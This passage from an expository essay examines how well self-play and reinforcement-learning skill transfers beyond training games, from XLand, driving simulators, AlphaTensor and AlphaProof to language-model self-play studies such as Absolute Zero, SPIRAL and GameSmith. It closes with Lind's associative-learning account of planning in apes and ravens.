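Most randomly generated tasks are far too easy or far too hard to learn from. The training program therefore accepted a task only if the agent did clearly better on it than it would by acting at random, hadn't already mastered it, and couldn't have scored well by luck. This kept the tasks' difficulty about right, much as an equal opponent does in self-play. When the researchers removed both this filter and a reward scheme that encouraged exploration, the agent learned nothing useful.

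The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. It earned some reward in 95% of 11,746 test tasks that were not used in training, including every task that people could solve. This is a low bar, since the agent only had to reach the goal for a moment. A stricter measure compared its scores with those of the best mixture of trained agents for each game. The agent reached at least 82% of that reference score in nine out of ten tasks, and 112% in the median task. These percentages don't compare the agent with people.

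The agent also faced 42 hand-written tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, neither of which it had met before. On average, it fulfilled its goal for 585 of the 900 time steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible score. It often seemed to experiment, moving objects around until it met the goal, rather than going straight to a solution. Stooke and colleagues describe its behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any one task. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task could greatly improve its score, while agents that started from random weights often failed completely.

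The designers had built in some of this flexibility. A goal in XLand can consist of alternatives, such as "A or B", and the network estimated the value of each alternative separately so that it could switch to the most promising one. It therefore did not have to learn that achieving A satisfies "A or B".

### Learning a new task without changing the weights

The XLand agent could use trial and error, but it had not been trained to improve from one attempt to the next. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent to do this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They extended XLand to more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks by adding rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The agent often couldn't see these rules and had to work them out by experiment.

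During training, the agent attempted each task one to six times in a row. After each attempt, which lasted 10 to 40 seconds, the world returned to its starting state but the agent kept its memory. An agent that used its first attempt to find out what the objects did could score better on later attempts, so the ordinary learning rule reinforced useful experiments. The researchers froze the weights after training, so any improvement on a new task had to come from what the agent stored in memory.

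The resulting Adaptive Agent solved new hand-written tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. In one task, it discovered the hidden rules in its early attempts, then found a solution that worked, and later refined it into a more rewarding one. Its weights stayed fixed during these attempts, as KataGo's do during a match. But it could draw on its earlier attempts, whereas KataGo has no memory of earlier games. Whether a trained player can use its skill on new tasks therefore depends on whether training has given it a way to learn without changing its weights.

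The team attributed the result to a vast range of tasks that differ by small steps, a large network that can look back over its memory, and automatic selection of tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The type of memory was critical. Networks that could look up particular past moments could adapt in these tasks, but a standard recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a fixed set of numbers, could not.

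The comparison with people covers only the last few minutes of learning. For the first four billion steps of training, the agent also learned to imitate a smaller, previously trained agent. At the simulator's rate of 7.5 steps per second, those steps alone equal about 17 years of nonstop play, all in XLand. The human players also had years of experience with objects, but they could use it in XLand even though they had gained it elsewhere.

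### Drivers trained by self-play

Driving is a test outside games, with roads and road users that exist independently of the training program. In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple presented Gigaflow, a simulator in which one policy controls all the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and learns by self-play, without examples of human driving. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the policy averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which it hit something or left the road.

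This record of reliability is impressive, but it isn't evidence of transfer. It comes from a self-play test, in which the same policy controlled the other road users, so they shared its habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people, much like the self-play cooks in *Overcooked*.

Gigaflow's policy may cope with unfamiliar conditions, because its designers varied the simulation at random during training. *TerraZero* (2026) credits this variation with making the policy robust. But the maps were all synthetic, and every road user moved in the same way. *SHRED* (2026) says that even pedestrians followed the cars' equations of motion, which were designed for a vehicle that steers like a bicycle.

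Researchers have since tried two ways of preparing such policies for real traffic. One is to reintroduce human data. *SPACeR* uses a large model of driving behaviour to reward the learner for acting like a human during self-play training. The other is to make the simulated traffic more varied. *SHRED* gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, rewards and destinations, and still uses no recorded human behaviour.

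A new task may also provide inputs in a form the trained player cannot use. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that earlier self-play drivers received lists of numbers describing their surroundings. Such a driver can use any map in the same format, but a car with cameras needs another system to produce the list. The paper instead trains a driver directly from images. To reduce the amount of experience this takes, it replaces reinforcement learning with DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and a teacher supplies the action it should have taken.

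Apple's result has also been hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt with different software, aimed at eventually driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance. Several parts of the training process were different, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the training method is sensitive to details.

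### What transfer seems to depend on

How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to whether skill will transfer. Hex and misère Hex look identical, but transfer between them failed completely until the network had trained again. Building a shelter around a cylinder looks like hide-and-seek, but hide-and-seek training didn't help. The same training helped a little with placing boxes on marked sites, even though that task required a kind of input the agents had never processed. Transfer seems to depend on whether the same features are useful and the same actions are still good.

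Zero-shot transfer requires a shared input format, and people supplied it in every successful case. Soemers and colleagues relied on Ludii's common description of games, and XLand's designers gave every task the same controls, objects and language for goals. Including the goal in the input is particularly important because it lets an XLand agent respond differently when the goal changes from holding a sphere to keeping away from it. Even a strong Hex network has no way to represent such a change.

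Variety in training probably explains much of the difference between the hide-and-seek agents and the later ones. The Adaptive Agents Team found that performance improved when agents trained on a richer range of tasks. But the XLand projects also used different networks and more elaborate training, and gave agents their goals as inputs, so we can't tell from a comparison with hide-and-seek how much variety contributed by itself.

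None of these tests involved an entirely different kind of task. The XLand test tasks recombined familiar objects and relations under familiar physics, even when the combination, such as Capture the Flag, was new. Success on them is still an achievement, because the agent could not have memorised its answers, and it is much more than the Sokoban agent managed when its plans faded on larger boards. But the designers decided in advance what could vary, and the agents became flexible about those things. For example, an XLand agent can't be given a chess position, because there is no way to describe one in XLand.

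## Whether the method works outside games

Designers can sometimes turn a problem from another field into a game. To do this, they need a program that can tell which moves are legal and what each one does. Each attempt must take little time and money, because the learner needs thousands or millions of them. Drug development gives clear results, but a clinical trial takes years. A program must also judge the attempts, because there are too many for people to judge. Essays are quick and cheap to produce, but no program can reliably judge them.

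A two-player game also gives the learner an opponent of about its own strength. Outside games, designers need another way to keep problems at the right difficulty.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (grids of numbers) in the usual way takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Every such method corresponds to a way of writing the same three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of very simple tables, one for each multiplication.

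*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero that looks for ways to multiply matrices by playing a game. The player subtracts one simple table of numbers per move from a starting table until only zeros are left. Each move loses a point, so the shortest game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. For 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. The new method works only in arithmetic that tracks just whether numbers are odd or even.

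The game has a single player, so AlphaTensor had no opponent to learn from. The researchers also trained it on puzzles with known solutions, which they made by adding random simple tables together. AlphaZero's search and learning rule worked on this problem without self-play in the strict sense.

### A proof checker as the referee

Mathematical proof is a much broader problem, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that treats Lean as a game.

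The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short line of Lean code. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n ≥ 0. The induction tactic replaces this with two goals, proving the claim for 0 and proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Lean rejects invalid tactics and works out which goals remain after valid ones. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

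AlphaProof's network has about 3 billion adjustable numbers. It proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses both outputs. There is no limit to the number of possible tactics, so the search tries only a sample of those the network proposes. Some tactics split a goal into parts, and the search has to prove all of them. A proof by induction, for example, needs both the case of 0 and the step from n to n + 1. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which favours short proofs.

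AlphaProof trained on a stock of problems instead of against an opponent. The researchers collected about a million problems in ordinary language and used a language model to translate them into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Some translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is usually still a meaningful statement that is either true or false. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, so it could learn from mistranslated problems too.

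For the hardest problems, the researchers added another round of training. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on these before returning to the original. The variants served much the same purpose as an equally skilled opponent in self-play, because AlphaProof could solve some of them before it could solve the original.

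At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of about 600 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Human contestants had nine hours in total, while AlphaProof's extra training took two to three days for each problem it solved. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand.

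This result relied on a great deal of human-written material. Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers have written over many years. People had also written the million original problems. But nobody supplied Lean proofs for the 80 million statements, so the program had to find them by trial and error, with feedback only from the checker.

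AlphaProof is therefore strong evidence that AlphaZero's training loop can work outside games, but it provides no evidence that the loop can do so from scratch. In July 2025, an experimental version of Google's Gemini language model scored 35 points at the olympiad without using a formal proof checker during the contest. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit.

### A model that writes its own exercises

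A language model is a network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. A base model has had only this kind of training. Many researchers then train the model further with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. People have to collect these problems, but self-play could remove that requirement.

The term "self-play" has a looser meaning here than in chess. In a method called SPIN, a model learns to prefer answers from a human-approved collection to answers written by its own earlier version. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to a game between a judge, which tries to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and a model that tries to make them indistinguishable. Once the model's answers match the collection, the game cannot improve it further. SPIN is therefore a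 form of imitation, and its success provides little evidence about whether a system can learn without examples.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the original idea. One language model plays two roles, a proposer that writes programming exercises and a solver that attempts them. Each exercise consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would give the stated output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python then runs the code to check the answer.

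The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for an exercise that the solver gets right a quarter of the time, and no reward for one that the solver always or never gets right. The formula gives the highest rewards for exercises the solver hardly ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. AlphaStar's rule for struggling agents, by contrast, favoured even matches.

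The only exercise the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. They measured the results on tests of coding and mathematics that people had written, and averaged the two subjects:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

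The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Meta makes Llama. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of adjustable numbers. The 7B Coder model finished 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. On Llama, however, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while a method that used human problems gained 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the contest between the two roles mattered. When they trained only the solver and the proposer wrote exercises without reward, the 7B base model reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both roles were trained. Four-fifths of the gain therefore came from practice on self-written exercises with reliably checked answers, and one-fifth from learning to set better exercises. Self-adjusting difficulty, the main advantage of self-play in board games, contributed rather little here.

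### Three small games played in text

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) kept the opponent and used real games. A language model played noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple trading game against itself. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move. The same kind of policy gradient that trained the Generals.io agent made the winner's text more probable and the loser's less probable.

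The method has to correct for the advantage one player gets from turn order, so Liu and colleagues subtract each player's average result from its reward. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a first player who wins 70% of games averages +0.4 and the second player averages −0.4. After the subtraction, the first player gets 0.6 for a win and the second player gets 1.4, because its wins are harder. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on other tasks fell.

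With the correction, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Training the model to copy 25,000 records of games played by a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the score only to 39.7. Self-play improved Qwen3-8B-Base by 10.1 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, by 2.0.

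Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against a player that moved at random failed completely. Training against a version of Google's Gemini helped, but less than self-play did. The researchers attribute this to the learner exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses. Their numbers better fit the explanation that the learner had nothing to learn from early in training, when it won no games against Gemini. Near the end it still won only 62.5% of its games, which is close enough to an even match for the results to be informative.

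They argue that the model learned ways of reasoning from the games and then applied them to mathematics. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to classify the reasoning. Late in training, it detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

Two other results make it less likely that the games taught much new reasoning. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced 90% of the full gain, raising the average to 43.4, though a game with three cards can't teach much about olympiad mathematics. The base model had also done worse than random play at noughts and crosses, winning 17.5% of its games against Gemini compared with 24.5% for random moves, probably because it often failed to state a legal move in the required form. Some of the improvement on the other tests may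 likewise have come from learning to reason at length and finish with a clear answer.

### How much of the gain comes from self-play

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The researchers wanted many more games than SPIRAL's three, so they had GPT-5 write them. One copy of GPT-5 wrote each game's rules and another wrote the code, inside a template that fixed how the game assigned rewards and hid information. A model from a different family then programmed the same rules independently, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different winners. This produced 26 new games, which they expanded into hundreds of variants by changing the rules, the board size or the wording of the description.

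Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to copy its reasoning and moves. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. The smaller model then played against itself and learned from the results. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of changing situations:

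| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.5 |
| Copying moves without the reasoning | 28.8 |
| Copying reasoning on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Copying reasoning on problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Copying reasoning on the new games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

The full method gained 19.4 points, of which 17.0 came from copying and 2.4 from self-play. By this count, self-play accounted for about an eighth of the improvement. Qwen3-32B produced the examples by playing against itself, but it learned nothing from those games. It already had the reasoning skills that the smaller model copied.

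Little of the gain from copying depended on games, as the score of 60.8 shows. The same amount of text from the same teacher, working on logic puzzles, spatial problems and competition mathematics, raised the average by 15.3 points. The new games added 1.7 points to that. The difference came from mathematics, where the model trained on games scored 45.7 and the model trained on non-game problems scored 40.6, even though 43% of the non-game material was competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the card and trading games gave the model practice in arithmetic. On Mistral-Nemo, a weaker model, training on the non-game problems gave a score 5.8 points higher than training on the games.

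The fall to 28.8 shows that the gains did not come from the moves themselves. A model that copied only the moves learned to answer without working anything out, and so lost an ability it had started with.

The 2.4-point gain may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the best of several saved versions from each self-play run but always used the final version of the models trained by copying. Copying alone also reached 63.5 in a separate test with 23 kinds of game, so a different selection of examples could account for part of the gain. Still, the gain is probably real on this model, since the self-play run stayed above its starting point at every version they tested and a second run with a different sampling scheme ended 2.5 points up. The gain was 2.8 points on Qwen3-8B-Base but only 0.9 on Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 on a fourth model, GLM-4-9B.

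Most of it also depended on a new way of calculating the expected result. SPIRAL keeps a separate running average for each game and each player, which is unreliable when the model meets hundreds of variants only a few times each. The new formula combines two estimates:

expected result = (4 × average of the other four plays + 4 × prediction from similar games) / 8

If the other four plays averaged 0.5 and similar games suggest 0.1, the expected result is their average, 0.3, and a win (scored as 1) counts for 0.7. The method also subtracts a rough value for the current position, calculated with a formula the designers supplied for each type of game. With SPIRAL's running averages in its place, self-play on the same games gained only 0.2 points.

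SPIRAL and GameSmith report different results on whether copying or self-play helps more. In SPIRAL's experiments, self-play from the base model gained almost twice as much as copying. In GameSmith's, copying the larger model on the same three games gained 15.1 points, and self-play then added 1.9. The studies used different tests and amounts of training, and self-play had less left to improve when it came second. GameSmith did not test self-play without the copying, or give the model trained on non-game problems a second stage of ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether self-play is better than practising on problems with known answers.

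### Reasoning that stays tied to the game

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that skill at games often fails to help elsewhere because a win rewards whatever reasoning came before it. A poker player may fold because "the opponent bet, which usually means a strong hand", or because it listed the cases and compared their expected values. Both kinds of reasoning can win the game, but only the second is useful in mathematics. Feng and colleagues call this problem domain specificity.

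Their other problem is contextual stasis. The rules and setting of a game stay fixed throughout, so shallow, repetitive reasoning can be enough to win. In a mathematical problem, each intermediate result can change what to do next.

Their remedy is to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning as well. If A is the usual advantage from the game's result, the learner now receives:

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The grade φ measures how abstract the reasoning is, from 0 to 1. The grade ψ measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game, from −1 to 1. A win with A = 0.8 counts for 1.0 if both grades are at their maximum and for −0.2 if both are at their minimum, so training can discourage the model from repeating a win.

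The formula multiplies losses as well as wins by φ. A loss with A = −0.8 counts as −0.6 after excellent reasoning and −0.2 after poor reasoning, so φ encourages abstract reasoning only if that reasoning leads to more wins than losses.

Feng and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 paper of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 50% to 60% on AMC-23, an easier one. In their rerun of SPIRAL, the model scored 45% on AMC-23, below the base model. But AIME has 30 questions and this version of AMC-23 has 40, so the gains were three correct answers on AIME and four on AMC-23, and the SPIRAL model got two fewer right than the base model. The base model's AMC-23 score is also uncertain, since Liu and colleagues had measured it at 42.4%. These results fit the diagnosis, but the differences are too small to establish it.

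The remedy also loses part of self-play's appeal. Evaluation no longer depends only on the rules of a game, but also on how a language model trained on human text rates the reasoning.

### What the base model already knew

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of human writing before self-play begins, including textbooks, worked solutions and discussions of games. When its scores rise after self-play, it may have learned to reason better or become more likely to use what it had already learned from people.

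The small amount of practice makes the second explanation plausible. GameSmith's self-play stage consisted of 200 updates on 128 decisions each, or 25,600 decisions. That is about as many moves as in 320 games of chess, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games. It would be surprising if a model acquired a general skill from so little experience, but much less surprising if it acquired the habit of using a skill it already had.

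Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that even meaningless rewards can bring out such habits. When they rewarded a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 at random, its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards gave no comparable benefit to Llama models, which suggests that the training had strengthened something particular to Qwen. Most of the self-play results above are also strongest on Qwen. Liu and colleagues point out that random opponents did not help in SPIRAL, so the rewards there must have mattered. But those rewards could still have worked mainly by bringing out existing abilities.

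In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained programs similar to MuZero on board games and turned the records of their searches into written explanations. Each explanation compares the chosen move with an alternative and follows the likely reply. After Qwen3-4B-Base had trained on this text, its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in unfamiliar board games rose from 15% to 45%. The programs learned to choose moves through self-play, without human games. But the language model learned by copying the explanations, and any mathematics it knew still came from its original training.

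### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds with probability p on one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

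Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 30%, compared with 11% for the base model. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

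Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models also already had a reasonable chance of producing the solutions that the trained models wrote. Copying a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. This fits GameSmith's results, where a large share of the gain came from copying. *Absolute Zero*'s lead author, Andrew Zhao, also worked on this study.

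One reply is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model outperformed the base model on recent AIME exams however many attempts they allowed. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and some of its judgments could be wrong.

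Another reply is that the training had been too short. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, describes a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model regularly solved some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. It improved most on tasks the original model had handled worst.

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning has no general limit of this kind. A network with random weights would not beat Stockfish in any realistic number of attempts, but after training it did. Yue and colleagues' result is better read as a finding about the short training runs then common for language models, which rewarded answers the model could already produce. The main scores for Absolute Zero, SPIRAL and GameSmith measure success on single attempts, so they can't show whether self-play did any better.

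### Gains that level off

So far, the gains from self-play have usually come early, whereas progress should continue if self-play kept producing harder problems. In Absolute Zero, the 3B model appeared to stop improving within about 200 training steps, even on tasks like those it had practised, but the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

A learner eventually has little left to learn from a simple game. Noughts and crosses, for example, is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and the learner gains little from a draw. When Li and colleagues trained four models on SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from about 10% of games to between 25% and 31%. With the larger collection of games, draws stayed at 15% or below. More variety also helped in the copying stage. With the number of examples fixed, the average score rose from 59.1 with four kinds of game to 63.5 with 23. Adding examples from the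 same games stopped helping after about 1,000.

A model that sets its own problems can also lack a reliable way to check its answers. *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) had one model write mathematics questions and another answer them, and treated the solver's most common answer as correct without using Python or a proof checker to verify it. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was increasingly trained on wrong answers. Lean and Python prevent this failure, but only for problems that someone can express in code.

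## What follows about animal and human cognition

Reinforcement learning draws heavily on theories of animal learning such as Thorndike's, and its success in games has led some psychologists to reconsider animal cognition. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, described a paradox in how researchers treat associative learning, the learning of links between stimuli, responses and rewards. AI researchers use it to achieve superhuman play at Go and chess, while researchers who study clever animals often ignore it, or test only its simplest forms and dismiss it when those fail.

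If associative learning can explain behaviour such as tool use in chimpanzees, species may differ mainly in curiosity, motivation, attention and the range of behaviours they can try. Otherwise, researchers still need to find the mechanism that explains such behaviour.

### Lind's two equations

Lind used a model that learns by chaining, from Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. A stimulus that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, and can then reinforce whatever behaviour led to it. For example, animal trainers sound a click before each piece of food until they can teach a rabbit something new with the click alone.

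Suppose an animal meets stimulus S, performs behaviour B and then meets stimulus S′. Each stimulus has an inborn value u, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and a learned value w. The animal also stores v, its estimate of how good it is to perform B on meeting S. After each step, the model updates both learned numbers:

change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

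The second equation is a form of temporal-difference learning. The textbook version changes the value V(S) by α × [r + γV(S′) − V(S)], where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Replacing r with u(S′) and V with w, and setting γ to 1, which removes discounting, gives Lind's equation. The first equation moves the value of a behaviour towards the same target.

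A raven that learns to pick up a stone and drop it into an apparatus for food has learned a chain of two steps. In Lind's simulations the food is worth 6, α is 0.2, and every v starts at 1. The table is based on the assumption that every w starts at 0, and it leaves out the small cost Lind attached to each action.

| Completed trials | Value of the apparatus (w) | Value of taking the stone (v) | The same v without the second equation |
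|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 0.17 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

In the first trial, taking the stone leads only to an apparatus with no value yet, so v falls to 0.80. The food then raises the value of the apparatus to 1.20. In the second trial, taking the stone leads to something worth 1.20, so v rises to 0.80 + 0.2 × (1.20 − 0.80) = 0.88. Over further trials v climbs towards 6, although the stone itself provides no food.

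The last column shows the older stimulus–response theory, in which only an immediate reward can strengthen a behaviour. Taking the stone brings the raven no immediate reward, so under this theory it learns not to take it. Lind also simulated this version, and it could not reproduce the behaviour of either apes or ravens. An experiment that rules out only this version therefore does not rule out associative learning.

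### Apes with hooks and ravens with bottle caps

Lind simulated two well-known studies that had been presented as evidence of planning in animals. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward with a tube or a hook. They then blocked access to the reward, let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects, and sent it to another room. After an hour, or 14 hours in one experiment, the ape could return and use the tool if it had taken it. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran similar tests on ravens, with a stone that worked an apparatus and a bottle cap that a person would exchange for food. The delays were 15 minutes and 17 hours.

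Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the same sequence of training and tests as the real ones. They chose the right object well above chance, as the real animals had, and the simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes. The simulation uses the same equations for both species, so this difference comes from the training. The ravens had practised 35 times with the bottle cap and had learned that the other objects were useless. The apes had practised as few as five times with the hook and had not learned this about the other objects. In a simplified choice among the four objects, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, Lind's settings give a raven about a 99% chance of taking the cap in its first test and an ape about a 45% chance of taking the hook.

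In some tests the ravens could take a small piece of food at once instead of the tool, and they usually refused the food, which looks like self-control. Lind's simulated ravens refuse it too, because the cap has a learned value close to 6 by then and Lind set the value of the small reward at 2.

The model also works across the delays, because the learned values are long-term memories. A simulated raven takes the cap because taking caps has led to rewards, and it has no representation of the next morning. Lind accepts that such a model can't imagine different outcomes, and says animals could be "stuck in time" and still show planning behaviour. Kabadayi and Osvath had defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn disposition. The model meets that definition, which suggests the definition is too weak to identify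 the ability they were looking for.

Lind's simulation fits worst for an experiment that Mulcahy and Call designed to exclude conditioning. Apes that returned with the hook got a reward without having to use the tool. If they had only learned that carrying a hook leads to food, they should have done well in this experiment too, but they returned with it in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicts. Lind replies that the link between the hook and the reward was unclear to the apes, and that raising the penalty on actions in the model would reduce the gap. Changing a setting after seeing the result gives a theory only weak support, though 16 trials are also weak evidence of foresight in apes.

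The simulated animals also had much less to work out than real ones. Lind gave them four or five possible behaviours, such as "take tube" and "use tube", and a handful of stimuli, already separate and labelled. He assumed that the animals could hold objects and find their way between rooms. These simplifications were reasonable for his purpose, but they help explain how his model can learn in a few dozen trials when AlphaZero needed 44 million games. A real ape has to recognise a tube from any angle and choose the relevant action from everything its hands can do.

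Lind concludes that associative learning can't be ruled out as a complete explanation of both studies, and this seems right. The animals had practised the correct behaviour beforehand and kept earning rewards for it during the tests, so they could have passed either by planning or out of habit. He doesn't claim to explain birds that hide food for later, such as scrub jays. Those birds probably depend on inherited specialisations, and his model can't distinguish present hunger from future hunger.

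### Why AlphaZero is an awkward example

Lind's paradox depends at least partly on AlphaZero, although his simulations don't. AlphaZero is one of the programs he cites as associative learners, but it chooses its moves by simulating what would follow from each one under the exact rules of the game. This is very close to what psychologists mean by planning, and Lind's own model has nothing like it.

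*Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) applied the standards of animal psychology to AlphaGo. Researchers who study insight in animals usually look for two capacities. One is mental scenario building, which means trying out actions mentally before acting. In a classic test, a raven sees food hanging from a perch on a long string. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then suddenly pulled up a length, stood on it, and repeated the sequence until it had the food, completing about 30 steps without an error. The other capacity is domain-general understanding, such as knowing that a rigid box could serve as a shelf even though it normally holds tacks.

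Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first capacity, because its tree search tries out moves without committing to them, drops those that turn out badly and explores some that its past experience doesn't favor. She argues that it lacks the second, using the example of Tibetan Go, where a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. A human Go player can adjust after hearing this rule, but AlphaGo has no way to take it in. She says the same of AlphaZero, because it learns each game separately and can't apply what it learns in one to another.

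If Halina is right about tree search, AlphaZero can't show what associative learning achieves without scenario building. Lind would do better to cite DeepNash or the Generals.io agent, which play at a very high level without search. Even then, Lind would be crediting associative learning with what large neural networks contribute. Lind's model stores a separate number for each stimulus and, as described, can't generalize to new stimuli the way a network generalizes to new positions.

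Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, so its planning is poor evidence that learning produces planners. The model-free Sokoban agent is better evidence, because it learned to plan without being given a search procedure. It also shows that associative learning and planning need not be rival explanations of an animal's behavior, since an animal might acquire a real ability to plan through a simple learning rule.

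### Habits and plans in the same animal

Psychologists and neuroscientists have their own evidence about how much animals rely on stored values, and they use the same distinction as AI researchers between model-free and model-based learning. Kool et al. (2018) describe the model-free strategy as roughly Thorndike's law of effect and link it to habits. They link the model-based strategy, which uses knowledge of what leads to what, to goal-directed action.

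Experiments can distinguish learning by Lind's two equations from model-based planning by changing the value of a reward without letting the animal repeat the action that earned it. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and then the food makes it ill in a different cage. The experimenter returns the rat to the lever but delivers no food. Under Lind's equations, the value of pressing hasn't changed, because it changes only when the rat presses and experiences what follows. A rat that knows which food the lever produces can work out that pressing is no longer worthwhile, and will press less from the start. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) note in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* that experiments of this kind have found signs of model-based planning.

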